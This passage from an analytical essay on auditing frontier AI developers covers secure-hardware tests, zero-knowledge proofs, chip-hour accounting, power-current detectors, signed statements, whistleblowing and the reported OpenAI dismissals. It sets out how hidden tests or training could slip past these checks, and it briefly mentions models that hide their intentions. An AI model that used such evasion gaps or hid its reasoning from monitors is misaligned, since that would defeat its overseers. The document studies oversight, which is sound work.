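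Baker and colleagues also point out that if a verifier stores programs securely, better detection methods might later expose a violation that today's methods miss. A developer that expects to be in business in five years therefore has to consider what an auditor will be able to find by then.

### Tests inside secure hardware

Sometimes the developer won't give the auditor its model, and the auditor won't share the test questions in case the developer trains the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read.

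The sealed environment first produces an attestation, a statement signed with the hardware vendor's secret key that identifies the software running inside. Once both sides have checked it, the developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and scoring program. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall result. It also signs a statement linking that result to the fingerprints of the model, questions and program, and publishes it in a public log.

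Customers could later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one that was tested. That would catch a developer that tested one version and released another. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and fingerprint checks would help with this.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three public tests. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 for the same model on an ordinary graphics chip, and was about a hundred times slower. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors. Schnabl and colleagues think a version built on suitable graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

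The model had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. A similar loss on a test of dangerous knowledge would make the model look safer than it is. The largest models need many chips working together, which the secure graphics chips under consideration did not support. Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor. Running the test on several vendors' systems would give more assurance about the result, but a flaw in any one of them could leak the model.

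Even a perfect version of this system would not show whether the test was any good. It also would not show whether the developer had practised outside the sealed environment, since the public log contains only tests run inside it.

### Proofs that reveal only the score

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. South, Camuto and colleagues applied this to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer runs its secret model on the test questions, then publishes the score, a fingerprint of the model, and a proof that the model with that fingerprint earned that score. The auditor can check the proof without having to trust a hardware vendor.

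The largest language model South and colleagues tested had only about 250,000 parameters, and generating a proof for one token of its output took 46 minutes. A 1,000-token answer would need about 32 days of computing, though several machines could share the work. Checking a proof took under three seconds. The researchers acknowledged that these limits prevented the system's use on frontier models.

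Later systems handle much larger models. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking AI output despite randomness, reports that zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. The paper cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days for commitments and 18 for proofs. The commitment estimate looks too high because, as Liang and colleagues note, a developer can reuse its commitment to the same model. But 18 days of proving would still be far too slow for most tests.

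In October 2026 Liang and colleagues reported a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, with less than half a second to check the proof. They did not time a complete proof of a real test, but added up separate measurements of the model's components on synthetic data, some of them estimated from smaller cases. Committing to the model took about two more minutes per billion parameters. Their method measures how well a model predicts a given text, which is much easier to prove than what an agent does with tools over several hours.

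*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs for AI, and concluded that the method needs more research before anyone can use it at frontier scale. That conclusion is about proving every answer a company sells, whereas an audit might need only a few hundred proofs. But an evaluator who can run the model herself gains little from a proof. Proofs would be more useful to someone the developer will never give access to the model, such as a foreign government.

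Like secure hardware, a proof can establish a score, but it doesn't show that the test was demanding or that it was the only one run. A simple automatic log is probably more useful than even a sophisticated proof against the kind of misreporting most likely at a frontier developer.

### Accounting for chips

It is harder to check whether a developer has declared all its activity, because the auditor has to look for work she hasn't been shown. One approach starts with the computing hardware. If she knows how much work the developer's chips can do and can verify the work the developer has declared, then the developer needs to explain how it used any remaining capacity.

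In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early method for checking large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, developers would keep records showing how training had produced it, and inspectors would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large run.

The sum is meaningful only if the declared training actually happened. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer give the auditor its training data, its code and the copies of the model it saved during training. The auditor can restart training from one saved copy and check whether the result is close to the next. A model also predicts data unusually well just after training on it, so the record is suspect if a saved copy shows no such improvement on the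 data it was supposedly just trained on.

These checks can require as little as 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the memory effect on models of up to a billion parameters, and concede that an auditor would almost certainly miss a change to a few pieces of data. Their method also relies on fixing a random order for the data in advance. According to Baker and colleagues, that doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning is where an auditor might most want to check whether training rewarded a model for hiding its intentions.

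*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use such accounting to prove that it has not carried out a secret training run. If verified receipts for all its work add up to the full capacity of its data centres, no capacity is left for unreported training. The balance below uses illustrative figures for a developer running 100,000 chips for a full year (8,760 hours).

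| | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 876 million | 100% |
| Verified declared work | 700 million | 80% |
| Left to explain | 176 million | 20% |
| Secret training run on 50,000 chips for three months | 110 million | 12.5% |
| Error of 5% in the total | 44 million | 5% |
| Secret test | 1 million | 0.1% |

Most of the 176 million chip-hours might be idle time, repairs and failed jobs. But a secret training run would use well over half of them, so the developer would need to invent a lot of idle time to hide it. A secret test using a million chip-hours could go unnoticed, because the 5% error is 44 times as large. Many tests are much smaller, and one using 64 chips for five hours would take 320 chip-hours, or about 0.00004% of capacity.

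A 5% error may be optimistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some steps to save memory. If this honest run took 150 million chip-hours, the declared figure would seem to account for only 100 million. Baker and colleagues note that chips can work at anything from below 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed. An auditor who assumes efficient use will therefore suspect honest developers with slow code, while one who allows for inefficiency makes it possible for a dishonest developer to hide work.

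Measuring the chips directly could narrow the error. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip ran a 168-million-parameter model. He fitted a detector to the current drawn when the chip was idle or answering prompts. The detector caught all 188 usable episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

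At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate estimated from one alarm is uncertain. An auditor could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips trigger the alarm together, as they would in a large training run. A more serious weakness is that the detector can fail if the recording of permitted work it learns from also contains training. In one trial, Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level, and the detector then missed all hidden training of one kind, with no sign that anything was wrong.

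The experiment also treated training as the forbidden activity. Frontier developers train models legitimately, so an auditor would need reliable recordings of many kinds of permitted work. A hidden safety test consists mostly of a model answering prompts, so the electric current it draws might look much like that of a customer's conversation.

Accounting for chip hours works for large training runs but not for small tests. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that uses thousands of chips for months. Even when the hours balance, a developer could have labelled a safety test as product research. Work on chips that the auditor doesn't know about, perhaps rented through another company, would be missing from both totals.

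### Signed statements and interviews

Asking the people who would know about a small missing test is usually a better way to find it. A senior officer could sign a statement that the auditor's list is complete. The statement should be specific, because a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously would be almost impossible to prove false. It could say, for example, that the list covers every test of biological abilities on a named model and its earlier versions, including abandoned tests and any run by contractors or subsidiaries.

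The statement costs very little and works for a model of any size. It proves nothing about the list, but it gives one person a reason to check it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. The manager in an earlier illustration, who gained $3 million from an on-time launch, would have to risk losing about $30 million for honesty to be in her financial interest, and few employers can impose such a loss. A criminal penalty might deter her more effectively.

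An officer might avoid unwelcome information to protect himself, so his statement should say whom he asked and what they answered. He would then want signed answers from the heads of the testing teams, who would want the same from their engineers. Each signature would make it harder to blame someone else later.

Interviews can uncover an omission even if the employee doesn't realise anything is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the company's declarations about their own work and asking whether these match what they remember. An engineer who sees four tests on the list and remembers five can mention the missing one without accusing anyone. Auditors should question people separately, because a group can agree on a story beforehand.

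They also propose that a wide range of employees make regular visits of equal length to a building the verifier controls, so that the company can't tell who reported something. If the company sent impostors, the verifier could catch them by comparing their names with published papers and asking questions that only someone in the job could answer. These precautions are meant for governments determined to deceive each other, and would seem excessive at most companies. Regular private meetings with every member of a testing team would have much of the same effect. But interviews can fail if only a few loyal people know about a misreport and all of them lie.

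### Whistleblowers and SB 53

Whistleblowers can report violations that auditors haven't asked about. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects typically involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a serious violation. They consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods ready to use now, though nobody knows how well these would work at a company that shared its secrets with very few people.

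Financial rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues, and pays them 10–30% of the fines their information helps bring about. The same share of a $1 million fine under California's SB 53 would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might not compensate a well-paid engineer for losing her job and her unvested shares. For the $1.2 billion maximum fine in the European example, the reward would be at least $120 million, which would more than cover those losses.

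SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation but doesn't offer them a reward. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is a breach, so the law protects them when they report one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

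These provisions protect reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. They don't mention private evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a hidden test would have a weaker claim to protection under SB 53 than one who tells the Attorney General. Adding accredited auditors to the list would extend protection to reports made to them. The law could also cover everyone who works on a model, because the person who notices a deleted test may be a computing technician with no safety duties.

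### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warning that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

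KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Balesni, who wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers said in their letter to OpenAI that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

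OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement on 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to the newspaper's first report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

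Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have found a serious leak, and a company that never punished leaks would soon stop admitting evaluators. Korbak also feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR in November. Still, if his account is accurate, it is hard to see why the company couldn't tell him privately and in writing what he had done.

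Deterrence suffers whoever is right, because OpenAI's other employees know that their colleagues lost their jobs and that two of those colleagues say the company cited contact with outside evaluators. In the illustrative example, the expected penalty from leaks for a misreport outside the audit frame was $36 million. It would fall to about $18 million if employees became half as likely to speak up. OpenAI later required Apollo to involve the company when an unlisted employee makes contact, which is unlikely to reassure employees.

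A developer could protect its secrets and its employees by writing down what each employee may tell an evaluator. Before dismissing anyone over such a conversation, it could submit the evidence to an arbitrator whom the evaluator also trusts. The arbitrator could keep the details private, and colleagues would still know that someone outside the company had seen the evidence.

### Which factor each method raises

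Different methods raise each of the four factors in the detection probability.

| Method | Factor it mainly raises | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running tests | Sensitivity | A false score fails to reappear |
| Registration | Sensitivity | Unreported runs stand out against the plan |
| Tamper-evident logs | Sensitivity | The developer can't rewrite a record unnoticed |
| Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs | Share examined | A computer can check many results in seconds |
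| Chip accounting | Coverage of large training runs | Undeclared work leaves hours unexplained |
| Officers' statements | Follow-through | A named person is responsible for the claim |
| Interviews | Coverage | Employees remember tests that aren't on the list |
| Whistleblowing | None of the four | It adds a separate chance of detection, inside or outside the frame |

If better logs raised sensitivity from 70% to 90% and signed statements raised follow-through from 80% to 90%, the detection probability would rise from 10.1% to 14.6%, and the expected penalty from $121 million to $175 million. If secure hardware also doubled the share examined to 60%, the expected penalty would reach $350 million. A developer that hid a small test outside the frame would avoid nearly all of this increase. To find that test, the auditor would have to rely mainly on someone who knew about it and felt safe enough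 to mention it.
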